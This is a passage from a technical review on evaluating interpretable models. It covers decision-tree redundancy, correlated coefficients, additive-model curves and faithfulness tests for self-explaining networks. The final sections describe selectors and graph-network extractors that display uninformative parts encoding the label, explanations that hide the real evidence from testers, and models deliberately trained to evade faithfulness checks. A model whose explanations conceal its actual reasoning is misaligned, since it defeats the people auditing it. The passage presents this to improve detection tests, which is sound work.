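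### What the heart-risk example shows

PREDICT, the New Zealand heart-risk model, is a more demanding case. It gives the probability of a cardiovascular event within five years as

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

where η is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and S is the probability that someone with η = 0 gets through the five years without an event. The model measures age, blood pressure and cholesterol as differences from the average, and it has separate versions for women and men. For women S is 0.9832, so a woman who is average on these measures and in the reference group on everything else has a risk of about 1.7%. If she has diabetes, the model multiplies her hazard, the rate at which events occur, by 1.72. Her risk is then 1 − 0.9832^1.72, or about 2.9%.

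Merry and colleagues conclude that their annotations have full coverage of both kinds and that PREDICT is therefore inherently explainable. But their criterion also requires every annotation to be valid, and several of the published annotations conflict with the evidence given for them or with each other.

- The annotation on smoking says that former smokers keep a 15–25% higher risk. The hazard ratios printed under it are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of 8–9%.
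- The annotation on diabetes says that it multiplies the hazard by about 1.4 at age 70. The printed coefficients give exp(0.544 − 0.0223 × (70 − 56.1)), or about 1.26, for women and about 1.21 for men.
- The annotation on demographic factors says that all their coefficients are statistically significant. Family history is one of those factors, and its own annotation says that the effect isn't significant in women.
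- Blood-pressure medication weakens the link between blood pressure and risk in the model. The annotations include this adjustment in the contribution from blood pressure and again in the contribution from medication, and then add the two together.

For a woman who takes the medication and whose systolic pressure is 20 points above average, the adjustment is −0.0043 × 20 = −0.086. Adding up the contributions as written applies it twice, which gives her a hazard about 8% lower than the one PREDICT calculates. The mistake is in how the parts combine, which compositional coverage is meant to get right.

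The authors could correct these errors in the written account without changing PREDICT. But the errors remained after a manual check against the original publications. A simple faithfulness test, adding up the described contributions for a few patients and comparing the totals with the model's, would have caught the double counting. The case therefore supports testing even when the model is a printed formula, because people often read a description of the formula instead, and whoever writes the description can make mistakes.

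### Whether the criterion could reject a model

Merry and colleagues say that meeting their criterion is sufficient for a model to be explainable, but not necessary. But they also define a model as inherently explainable if and only if a complete, valid set of annotations exists, and they suggest that regulators could reject models whose developers don't supply one, or limit those models to research. These positions are consistent if the criterion is a burden of proof. A regulator can reject a model because its developer hasn't explained it, without claiming that nobody could.

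The paper does try to show that dense neural networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, will fail. Even a small one, with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output, has 336 connections. There are 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, ways to choose a subset of them, and Merry and colleagues argue that finding the meaningful subsets is intractable. The number of subsets isn't enough to show this, because a decision tree with 336 branches has just as many, and they count trees as explainable because the paths through a tree show where to divide it. Their argument depends on dense networks offering no such guidance, which makes an explanation hard to find but doesn't show that none exists.

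An empty statement can also satisfy the formal conditions. A developer could treat an entire neural network as one piece and say that it computes the function its weights define. That statement is true and covers every node. Merry and colleagues concede that a one-line description of their 10,000-variable regression also passes. Only the audience can reject such statements, by saying it has learned nothing from them. Merry and colleagues accept this and compare it to peer review, where each field sets its own standards. They suggest that readers' acceptance of the PREDICT case study would be evidence for the framework. The mistakes in the case study make that inference risky, because readers may accept an account without recalculating anything.

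The criterion is more useful for rejecting explanations than for rejecting models. Each annotation is a definite statement with cited evidence, so a reviewer can find out which ones are wrong. A regulator following Merry and colleagues' proposed procedure would have good reason to return their PREDICT explanation for correction.

### What official documents ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, proposes four principles for explainable AI systems (NIST, 2021). A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, individual users should be able to understand the explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system generated its output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. These principles apply to explainable AI systems in general, and NIST gives no separate version for models that are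 interpretable by design.

NIST's 2020 draft described self-explainable models as ones that are themselves the explanation, according to *NIST Solicits Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Such a model would satisfy the principle of giving reasons almost automatically. Rachel Haga, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, pointed out in her comments on the draft that this doesn't guarantee it meets the other principles. She wrote that a regression with thousands of variables could explain its output with high accuracy and still be no help to a person trying to understand it.

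The EU's AI Act instead sets out what people should be able to do with the information. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 13 will require providers to design those systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Neither article exempts models that are interpretable by design or specifies how to test whether an explanation is faithful. A provider could therefore cite a model's structure as its evidence, and the articles leave open whether that is enough.

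Without a prescribed test, developers may check something easier than interpretability. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) set out to make interpretability a requirement that engineers can verify. For linear regression, which they take to be inherently interpretable, they required the developer to save the training data, test data, preprocessing steps and fitted equation. They then repeated the steps in a spreadsheet, got the same equation and concluded that the model had met its interpretability requirement.

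Keeping these records is good practice, and the procedure shows that other people can reproduce the model. But a regression on 10,000 variables, or one whose variables have meaningless names, would also pass. The claim of interpretability rests entirely on the assumption that linear regressions are interpretable, which the procedure doesn't test.

### What the sides still disagree about

The dispute about faithfulness is over how much of the model an explanation must account for. Nauta and Seifert, like Rudin, treat a prototype network's reasoning as visible from the similarity scores onward. Merry and colleagues' criterion would require a verified statement about every node, including those in the layers that turn an image into those scores, and few prototype networks could meet it. The hidden layers matter to a user if they make the displayed explanation misleading. A tester can check for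 this without understanding those layers, by changing the patch that the network displays and seeing whether the score and the prediction respond as the explanation implies.

Such a test can't show what a prototype or a concept means. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which people looked at groups of image segments that an algorithm had sorted into concepts. When researchers added a segment that didn't belong, participants identified it 97% to 99% of the time. But when asked to describe a concept in one word, only 56% of participants gave the most common word or a synonym. People can agree that a set of images belongs together and still disagree about what unites them, so a designer's label for a concept needs its own evidence.

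Researchers agree more widely that usefulness needs separate evidence, though not on whether it belongs in the definition of interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish usefulness from faithfulness. Merry and colleagues define an explainable model partly by what its audience can understand, but say their framework doesn't assess whether an explanation is useful. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for asking people to do the task. In one study that Nauta and Seifert cite, how accurately heat maps located the object in an image had almost no correlation with participants' confidence when predicting the model's output.

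The sides disagree most sharply about robustness, because they don't agree on what a change in the explanation reveals. Lee and colleagues warn that a finding that doesn't recur across runs may be noise, while Rudin and her co-authors set robustness aside. Cropping or rotating a photograph can make ProtoPNet match it to different prototypes, even prototypes from other classes. If the network responds to different features after the crop, the new explanation is faithful and the model itself is unstable. If it still responds to the same features, the explanation is at fault. A tester has to compare the network's internal scores before and after the crop to find out which has happened.

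## What still needs testing in small linear models, trees and additive models

Small linear models, decision trees and additive models have no hidden layers, so the model itself is the explanation. Once someone has checked that the software runs the model shown, there is no need to test whether the explanation matches the model. Evaluators still need to test what people conclude from it, because people can read the numbers correctly and still draw false conclusions about what the model would do with other inputs or about the data behind it.

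### Tree paths with surplus conditions

Suppose a tree has two yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, and otherwise outputs x₂. A bank might use it to approve every homeowner (x₁ = 1) and every other applicant with a steady income (x₂ = 1). A tenant with a steady income follows the path x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, and the bank approves her. Her steady income guarantees approval whether or not she owns a home, but if the bank gives her the whole path as the reason, she may think it matters that she rents.

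Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use the same two-input tree to define redundancy. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output c on an input v if

f(x) = c for every input x that has xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

A sufficient reason S is irreducible if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A path is redundant if its conditions are sufficient but not irreducible. Here {x₁, x₂} is sufficient, but so is {x₂}.

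The path is still a true record of the tests that the tree ran. An auditor checking the software needs that record, but an applicant who wants to know what secured the result needs the shorter reason. An evaluator can find the shorter reason by dropping one condition from the path and checking every leaf with a different output. If the remaining conditions still rule out all those leaves, the dropped condition was unnecessary. In the bank's tree, the only leaf that outputs 0 lies at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0. The condition x₂ = 1 rules that leaf out by itself, so x₁ = 0 is unnecessary. The condition x₁ = 0 doesn't rule it out, so x₂ = 1 has to stay. Changing one input at a time and watching the output isn't an adequate substitute, because it can wrongly reject a true reason, as it did with the Florida rule list.

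Redundant paths are common in decision trees. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and 46.9% in trees from ITI. In some trees the share exceeded 85%. They also found that 55% to 75% of paths were redundant in trees that others had published as optimal and sparse. One of these trees, trained on tic-tac-toe positions, has a path that tests five features although two of them guarantee the output.

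They also report that redundant paths cover up to 98% of the feature space in some trees. That figure counts possible combinations of feature values, many of which may never occur, so it doesn't mean that 98% of real cases get a redundant explanation. Surplus conditions are also less of a burden in shallow trees, such as the Interpretable AI trees, which were at most six levels deep. In a deeper tree trained on thyroid data, a path 40 steps long had irreducible reasons with only five or six features.

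Izza and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't call trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That definition matters because someone can easily follow a path of four conditions and still misjudge which of them the result depended on.

Better training can't always remove the redundancy. For example, a tree might compute a function that outputs 1 if at least one of m inputs is 1. Whichever input the tree tests first, a value of 1 determines the output, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with m − 1 inputs. Some path to an output of 1 therefore tests all m inputs, even though the last input being 1 is enough to determine the output.

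Like the bank's two rule lists, two trees can make the same decisions for different reasons. If the bank's tree tests income first, the tenant's path shrinks to x₂ = 1. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, note that such equivalent trees give different importance to the same variables, and that most training programs return one of them arbitrarily. The trees also handle missing values differently. If x₁ wasn't recorded, the bank's original tree can't get past its first test, even when x₂ = 1 would determine the decision. The group, which includes Rudin, instead represents a tree as a logical formula, here "x₁ or x₂", which doesn't depend on the order of the tests.

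*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a quick test of whether two trees are equivalent. The test compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different output. The trees are equivalent if and only if no input could follow both paths in any of these pairs.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, extend the argument to ordered rule lists. In the Florida list that CORELS produced, a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence reaches the last line, "otherwise, predict no arrest". That line doesn't state the reason for her prediction, which depends on why the three rules above it don't apply to her. Her age and single prior offence are enough to rule out all three, but so are her sex and single prior offence. Each pair needs both facts, and the printed list gives no grounds for preferring one pair. Marques-Silva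 and Ignatiev argue that people usually can't find such reasons by inspection and need software to compute them, but only an experiment with readers could confirm the claim about inspection.

### Coefficients that share one effect

In linear models, correlated inputs can mislead a reader in a similar way. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income in thousands of pounds, once as the applicant states it (u) and once as the payslips show it (v). The two figures rarely differ by much. Three models compute the scores 2u, u + v and 3u − v, where a higher score means the applicant is more likely to repay. For someone with u = 30 and v = 30.1, the scores are 60, 60.1 and 59.9.

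They are so close because any score au + bv can be rewritten as

au + bv = (a + b)/2 · (u + v) + (a − b)/2 · (u − v)

The sum a + b is 2 in all three models. The difference a − b is 2, 0 or 4, but it multiplies u − v, which is close to zero for almost everyone. The data therefore constrain the sum fairly well but the difference very little. Each set of coefficients accurately describes its own model, but each could lead readers to a different mistake about the applicants.

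| Coefficients | True of the model | False conclusion about the data |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Changing the payslip figure has no effect on the score | Payslip income doesn't predict repayment |
| (1, 1) | A rise of 1 in either figure adds 1 to the score | Stated income and payslip income are separate influences of equal strength |
| (3, −1) | If stated income stays fixed, a higher payslip figure lowers the score | People with higher payslip income repay less often |

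The last conclusion is false because people with higher payslip income nearly always state a higher income too. When both figures rise by 1, the score rises by 2.

The bank's model may depend more on the training method than on the applicants. A penalty on the number of inputs leads to (2, 0), and the bank might then report that payslips "don't matter" when it has only told the software to use as few inputs as possible. A penalty on the sum of squared coefficients leads to (1, 1), because its sum is 2, while the sums for the other two models are 4 and 10.

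The three models give different scores to unusual applicants. If an applicant states an income of 30 but her payslips show 20, the models score her 60, 50 and 70. The third model gives her extra points for overstating her income. A tester who looks only at typical applicants won't notice this.

### Additive models with similar accuracy and different curves

An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

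g(μ) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here μ is the prediction and g is a link function, which puts the prediction on a scale where the contributions add up. For yes-or-no outcomes, μ is a probability and g is usually the log-odds, ln(μ / (1 − μ)). This makes the curves harder to read, because the same rise in a curve can change the probability by different amounts. A rise of 1 takes a person's risk from 5% to about 13%, or from 50% to about 73%. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that link functions and interactions between inputs affect how far a person can work through an additive model by hand.

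The curves also depend on the algorithm that fits them. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several algorithms on ten data sets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four of the algorithms had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%.

Additive models trained on the same data often showed different effects for the same feature. On data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, race had almost no effect in a model from EBM-BF, an algorithm that concentrates on the most useful features, but a strong effect in a spline model, which uses smooth curves. The two models' AUCs were 74.5% and 74.3%, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. Length of stay had no effect in a model from a third algorithm, FLAM, which favours flat curves, but predicted risk rose steeply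 with it in the spline model.

Each curve is exact for its own model, but EBM-BF's flat race curve is not evidence that the data are free of racial disparity. Chang and colleagues explain that an algorithm that prefers few features can move the effect of race into a correlated feature such as a postcode, much as the coefficients (2, 0) put the whole effect of income on one of two figures.

They also found signs that sparse models predict less well for small groups. They compared EBM-BF with EBM, a version that cycles through all the features. On the Florida data, EBM-BF's prediction error was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the error was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Census data on income offer somewhat better evidence. EBM-BF's error there was higher for every racial group, by 19% for the 271 people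 recorded as "Other" compared with 5% overall.

A curve can also reproduce a pattern in the data that has little to do with how the world works. Chang and colleagues fitted models to intensive-care records that included a measure of how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. In the EBM and FLAM models, the risk of death dropped sharply where this measure equalled 332. Staff usually hadn't measured it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. A doctor would be wrong to interpret the drop as physiology, but an analyst could use it to find the filled-in values. The spline model missed the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with values between 300 and 600.

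Jagged curves aren't always closer to the truth. The researchers also generated artificial outcomes from models with known curves and tested how well each algorithm recovered those curves. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, tree-based algorithms such as EBM produced sudden jumps. Each algorithm tended to do best when the same algorithm had generated the true curves. Chang and colleagues, including Rich Caruana, who helped develop EBM, recommend tree-based methods overall. But when they scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 on its worst results in this test, FLAM averaged 53.8 and EBM only 38.1.

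Even a single algorithm can produce different curves from the same data. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained EBM on bicycle-rental data in 92 configurations. They varied which minor features it left out, how many interactions it included, how finely it could divide each feature, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. They report that accuracy was comparable throughout, but the curves visibly differed. Because they chose settings that kept the most predictive features, the experiment shows how much freedom an analyst can have, but not how often models with different curves are about equally accurate.

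The neural network in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* computes a separate curve for each rating factor. Its designers can require a curve to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall, because insurers often need prices to behave that way. A customer who sees a steadily rising curve can't tell how much of its shape comes from the claims data and how much from the constraint. The insurer could refit the model without the constraint and publish both curves.

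### When a simple model becomes large

A person can sometimes follow one prediction without reading the whole model. One of the trees that Izza and colleagues trained has 9,969 nodes, and nobody is likely to read them all. But for one 48-step path through it, the values of nine features are enough to guarantee the prediction, and none of the nine can be dropped. A patient reader could check that. To get the exact score from a linear or additive model, a reader has to add up every non-zero term for each prediction.

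Some questions about simple models are also hard for computers to answer. Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time method takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, which is usually manageable. Nobody knows a method that always answers an NP-hard question in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

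| Question about decision trees | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find one irreducible reason for a prediction | Polynomial time |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard |
| List the irreducible sets of features whose change could alter the prediction | Polynomial time, with at most one set for each path to a different output |
| List all irreducible reasons | Their number can grow exponentially |
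| Decide whether two trees are equivalent | Polynomial time |
| Find the smallest tree that fits the data | NP-hard |

These results describe how difficulty grows with tree size, so a ten-leaf tree may still be easy to explain. However, an irreducible reason may not be the shortest one. Software that removes conditions in one order may stop at five features when another order would have left three. Removing surplus conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds for each Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds for training it.

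For a scoring system, a reader can check by addition whether a reason is sufficient. On the sleep apnea table, the 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure scored 2 and qualified for a test. Her age and blood pressure are sufficient if the total stays above the cut-off of 1 when everything else takes its least favourable value. Those values are −6 for being female and 0 for body mass index, so the total is still 2. Everyone aged 60 or older with high blood pressure therefore qualifies, whatever their sex or weight. This rule isn't written in the table, so a reader has to do the sum to find it.

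### Asking users to predict the output

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition of interpretability that users can test. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ a translation from the model's codes into the user's words. The model is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

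They call this property inference equivariance. For the input (0, 1), the left side is the output of the bank's tree, 1, translated as "approve". The right side is the user's prediction of what the bank will do, given the input translated as "tenant with a steady income". The tree is completely interpretable to this user if the two answers match for all four possible inputs, and partly interpretable if they match for three.

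On this definition, the same model can be interpretable to one person and not to another, and small models have a clear advantage. The sleep apnea table distinguishes only 24 kinds of patient (two age groups, two blood-pressure groups, three weight groups and two sexes), so a user could go through all of them. A model that takes images of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to what the paper says, but still too many for anyone to check.

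Barbiero and colleagues prove that a user can avoid the full check only if the prediction depends on a smaller set of variables that keeps all the relevant information, and the user's words for those variables apply to the same things as the model's codes. A tree that uses five columns of a 100-column table meets the first condition, so the user needs to consider only those five. The second condition needs a separate check, which is much harder when a neural network computes the variables.

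When a full check is impossible, a random sample gives a rough answer. If a user correctly predicts the model's output for all 30 cases in a random sample, the user's true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

A sample of typical cases can also miss the misreadings described above. The tenant may correctly predict her approval while believing that renting helped. A user who thinks the bank's coefficients are (1, 1) will predict almost the same scores that a model with (2, 0) would give. Testers should therefore add altered cases, such as the same applicant as a homeowner, or an applicant whose two income figures are far apart.

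The definition also doesn't limit how much effort the user may spend. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. Someone with a calculator and enough time could match the predictions of a regression with 10,000 coefficients. A practical test needs a time limit and a rule about which tools people may use.

### Checks for these models, and a reply

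Developers of these models can check for the problems above in four ways.

- For a tree or rule list, compute an irreducible reason for each prediction and show it beside the path, with a note if there are others.
- For a linear model, identify groups of correlated inputs, report the effect of changing them together, and compare alternative fits on cases where those inputs diverge.
- For an additive model, plot the curves from several fitting algorithms on the same axes, and mark any filled-in values and imposed constraints.
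- For all three, ask the intended users to predict outputs for typical and altered cases within a set time.

Defenders of these models can reply that the fault lies with how people read them, not with the models. The paths, coefficients and curves are all accurate, and anyone can correct a misreading by calculating from the model itself, without an approximation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept much of this. They deny that people can read good explanations directly from such models, but they think an important reason to use them is that software can compute rigorous explanations efficiently. That computation is hard for many other kinds of model.

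The reply works well for trees, because removing a surplus condition from an explanation doesn't change any of the bank's decisions. It is weaker for correlated inputs and additive curves. People can't tell from reading one model, however carefully, that other models fit the data equally well. The bank has to choose one of these models, and its choice determines whether the applicant who overstated her income scores 50, 60 or 70.

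## Whether the explanation shown accounts for the prediction

A neural network that explains a prediction by showing a selected phrase, part of a molecule or a patch of an image doesn't show most of its computation, unlike a printed decision tree or scoring system. So a tester has to change the input and see whether the network responds as the explanation implies.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

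The explanation "this patch raised the score for heron" is too vague to test until someone says what should happen without the patch. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They write about large language models, but their advice suits any network. Researchers should name the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the changes they may make to find it (the intervention class), and the hypotheses they can't tell apart using those changes (the equivalence class).

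For the heron, the tester could paint over the patch with the surrounding water and measure how much the heron score falls. A fall of the predicted size supports the claim that the network used the patch. But if the patch contains both a beak and a reed, the result doesn't show whether the network used the beak or the reed. To distinguish them, the tester would have to remove the beak and keep the reed.

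Joshi and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from correlations. If a network highlights beaks more often in photographs that it labels as herons, that doesn't show that the beaks affect the label. Even an intervention may not explain an individual prediction, because researchers usually report an average over many inputs. A loan applicant who receives a reason for her refusal needs someone to test that reason on her own application.

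### Sufficiency, necessity and a combined score

To put a number on sufficiency, S, a tester can take the share of changes outside the highlighted part that leave the prediction as it was. Necessity, N, is the share of changes to the highlighted part that alter it. Researchers often combine them with the harmonic mean:

F = 2SN / (S + N)

Suppose a bank's network highlights one field of a loan application. The tester changes the other fields 100 times, and the decision stays the same in 90 trials. The tester then changes the highlighted field 100 times, and the decision changes in 10. So S = 0.9, N = 0.1, and their harmonic mean is F = (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. The ordinary average would be 0.5. The harmonic mean stays near the lower number, so a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on the other.

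Several problems could produce a score of 0.18. The network may ignore the highlighted field, or another field may contain the same evidence, as when a bank records income twice. The changes may also have been too small to matter. Testers should therefore report S and N separately and say what changes they made.

The formulas also differ between papers. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, define the two quantities as

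Suf = exp(−p), Nec = 1 − exp(−q)

where p is the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the prediction, and q is the share of changes inside it that do. They write that Nec is 1 when every change alters the prediction, but the formula gives 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. An explanation that passes every trial would therefore get a combined score of about 0.77, where the plain shares would give it 1. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found a more serious problem, which is that an explanation can score high on one faithfulness measure and low on another. A published score means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

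### What to put in place of the removed part

The network requires a value for every pixel, so part of a photograph can't be deleted, only replaced. Hooker and colleagues' experiment with blanked pixels showed that an unfamiliar replacement can badly distort a test. The replacement should therefore be something the network was trained on.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides an image collection for testing how each part of a bird affects a model's prediction. Its software draws 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. It can redraw the same bird from the same angle without its beak, filling the gap with ordinary background. The 50,000 training images also include birds with missing parts. If three species share all the parts that remain, the network learns to divide its prediction equally among them. Because birds with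 missing parts are normal inputs for the network, a change in the score when the beak is removed reflects the loss of the beak.

To test an explanation, evaluators remove each part in turn, record how far the score falls, and check whether the explanation ranks the parts in the order of those drops. They also test sufficiency by deleting every part the explanation marks as unimportant, and necessity by deleting the important parts. A separate check prevents an explanation from doing well by highlighting everything.

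Because the researchers designed the species, they know which sets of parts are enough to identify each one. A network that names the species correctly almost every time must be using at least one of those sets. When several sets are enough, the researchers need the removals to determine which a particular network uses.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet did best overall. It is interpretable by design and classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches. All 24 combinations were weak at ranking the bird's parts by importance. ProtoPNet did poorly. Only 510 of 1,000 patches that it matched to a prototype had a bird part in common with that prototype, and about 26% of its patches didn't touch any of the bird's parts. These comparisons are approximate, because the researchers had to decide how to convert each kind of display into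 scores for five parts. The test also removes one part at a time, which assumes that the parts contribute separately.

The same principle works for other data. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) generated networks of linked points in which the label depends on whether the links form triangles. They made each negative example by removing one link from every triangle in a positive example, so the two classes differ in little else. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that researchers rarely have a known correct explanation to compare with when they use real data.

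A test also needs a random explanation for comparison. Suppose a film review has 200 words, 60 of them words of praise. A random choice of 20 words will contain about six words of praise, which may be enough for the network to predict a positive review. If the highlighted 20 words preserve the prediction in 95% of reviews, that is weak evidence for the explanation when random words preserve it in 93%. Joshi and colleagues warn that even well-designed measures can give good scores to structure that is no different from a random baseline. The random part should match the size and shape of the highlighted part, since one large patch and twenty scattered pixels disturb an image in different ways.

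### When the selected words are a code

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the words that the selector passes on. This seems to guarantee that those words are sufficient for the prediction, but they may not explain it.

Suppose, though, that the selector learns to pick the word "the" from positive reviews and "a" from negative ones, and the predictor learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative. The model can be highly accurate, and its explanations are as short as possible. But the selector has already classified the review using words that it doesn't show, and the word it picks only encodes the result. This can happen without anyone intending it if designers train both parts together and reward them for accuracy and brevity, because the code scores highly on both.

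For example, the model classifies the review "The plot is a mess but the acting is wonderful" as positive, and the selector picks "the" as the explanation. The table shows how this explanation performs when the tester reruns the whole model after each change.

| Change to the review | Response of the model | Does "the" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase everything except "the" | The selector can only pick "the", so the prediction stays positive | Yes |
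| Erase every "the" | The predictor no longer gets its signal for praise, so the prediction changes | Yes |
| Keep "the" and take the other words from a negative review | The selector picks "a", so the prediction turns negative | No |
| Keep "the" and try many subsets of the other words | "The plot is a mess" makes the selector pick "a" | No |

A tester who only erased words would find S = 1 and N = 1, the best possible score, for an explanation that means nothing. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a genuine reason and a code belong to the same equivalence class when erasure is the only intervention. The tester can tell them apart by changing the hidden evidence while keeping the selected word. The tester must also rerun the selector after each change. If the altered review goes only to the predictor, along with the original selection, the code passes every sufficiency test, because that selection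 hides the changed words from the predictor.

People would quickly become suspicious of a model whose explanation was the word "the". But the selector could use more plausible words for the same purpose, and only an intervention would reveal that. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a similar problem.

### Graph networks that explain themselves

The best recent evidence about such codes comes from graph networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, and a graph network repeatedly updates the numbers stored at each node using those of its neighbours. A self-explaining graph network is a select-then-predict model, in which an extractor e selects part of the graph G and a classifier g predicts from that part, so the whole model is f(G) = g(e(G)).

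Popular designs for such networks reward accuracy and small explanations. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that, under these objectives, a perfectly trained network that is always right and clearly includes or excludes each edge will display the smallest part of the graph that produces the same prediction when the classifier receives it alone.

That explanation can have zero faithfulness. Suppose the task is to say whether a graph contains any edges, and the graph contains three. One edge is enough for a positive answer, so the network displays only one, and the explanation's sufficiency is 1. But removing that edge leaves the other two, so the answer doesn't change and the explanation's necessity is 0. Faithfulness, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is therefore also 0.

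This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the single edge is a true and complete reason for the answer, just as one steady income was enough for the bank to approve the tenant. The zero comes from requiring the edge to be necessary when any of several edges would be enough. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that when the task is to find a pattern somewhere in the graph and the answer is positive, the smallest part guarantees that answer whatever else the graph contains.

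Another, more worrying result is that two different rules can produce the same explanation, so a user can't tell from it which rule the network applies. The rules "the graph has an edge" and "every node has an edge" both give a positive answer for a triangle, and in both cases the smallest explanation is a single edge with its two end nodes. Under the second rule, however, this explanation doesn't guarantee a positive answer, because the answer becomes negative if the third node is present but unconnected. A sound explanation for that rule needs two of the triangle's edges, which together reach all three nodes.

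Their remedy is a network with two channels. One is an ordinary self-explaining graph network, and the other is a simple, readable rule about the nodes that ignores how they connect. The model learns whether to use one channel or both. On three synthetic and five real data sets, it performed as well as or better than standard self-explaining networks.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe a failure that is much harder to excuse, in which the explanation omits all the evidence that the model used. In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then display the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier reads the displayed node's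 colour and is right every time. Both the green and the violet node appear in every graph, so the extractor could not have worked out the label from either one.

They prove that, for five published designs, a network using such a code can reach the best possible value of its training objective. The proof assumes that a fixed rule determines the labels and that the extractor makes clear-cut choices. It shows that these objectives don't penalise such a code, not that training will produce one.

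To find out whether existing tests would detect unfaithful explanations, the researchers trained networks to present irrelevant parts of the input as explanations, such as background pixels in images of digits and punctuation in film reviews. This barely reduced accuracy. On a set of molecules, for example, a design called GSAT got 79.6% right, compared with 80.6% after normal training. The researchers then ran several faithfulness tests on these explanations, which a good test should reject, and allowed each test up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. The table gives the average share of GSAT's bad explanations that each of four tests rejected.

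| Data | Erase the rest | Erase the explanation | Swap the rest with another graph's | Try many partial graphs (EST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12% | 15% | 3% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21% | 5% | 99% | 94% |
| Film reviews | 51% | 19% | 7% | 62% |

The swap test should in principle expose a code, as it did in the example with "the". It worked very well on digits and molecules but hardly at all on the other data. Even a test that seems sound in theory therefore needs to be tried on explanations known to be wrong.

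The last column is the researchers' own proposal, the Extension Sufficiency Test. For an explanation R of a graph G, it is

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

where d measures how far the prediction moves. In words, the tester keeps the explanation, adds back various pieces of the original graph, and records the largest change. With the coloured nodes, for example, the tester might keep the violet node, the green node and only the red nodes, and the answer would change from positive to negative. Nobody can try every combination in a large graph, so the test can miss a bad explanation, though it catches more of them as the tester tries more graphs. It can also reject a good explanation if a partial graph confuses the network. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a deceptive explanation.

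Codes also appeared without anyone planting them. In film reviews, a design called DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words when the researchers limited it to 10% of each review. It was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% when it could keep 60%. Another design, SMGNN, classified 86.8% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels. But SMGNN picked emotional words from the reviews, and GSAT highlighted the digits. The outcome depends on the design, the data and the settings, so a good result on one data set doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

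GSAT's explanations for film reviews passed EST every time because GSAT displayed the entire review, which is always sufficient but doesn't show which parts mattered. The test needs a limit on the size of the explanation, or a penalty like the one in FunnyBirds for highlighting parts that don't matter.

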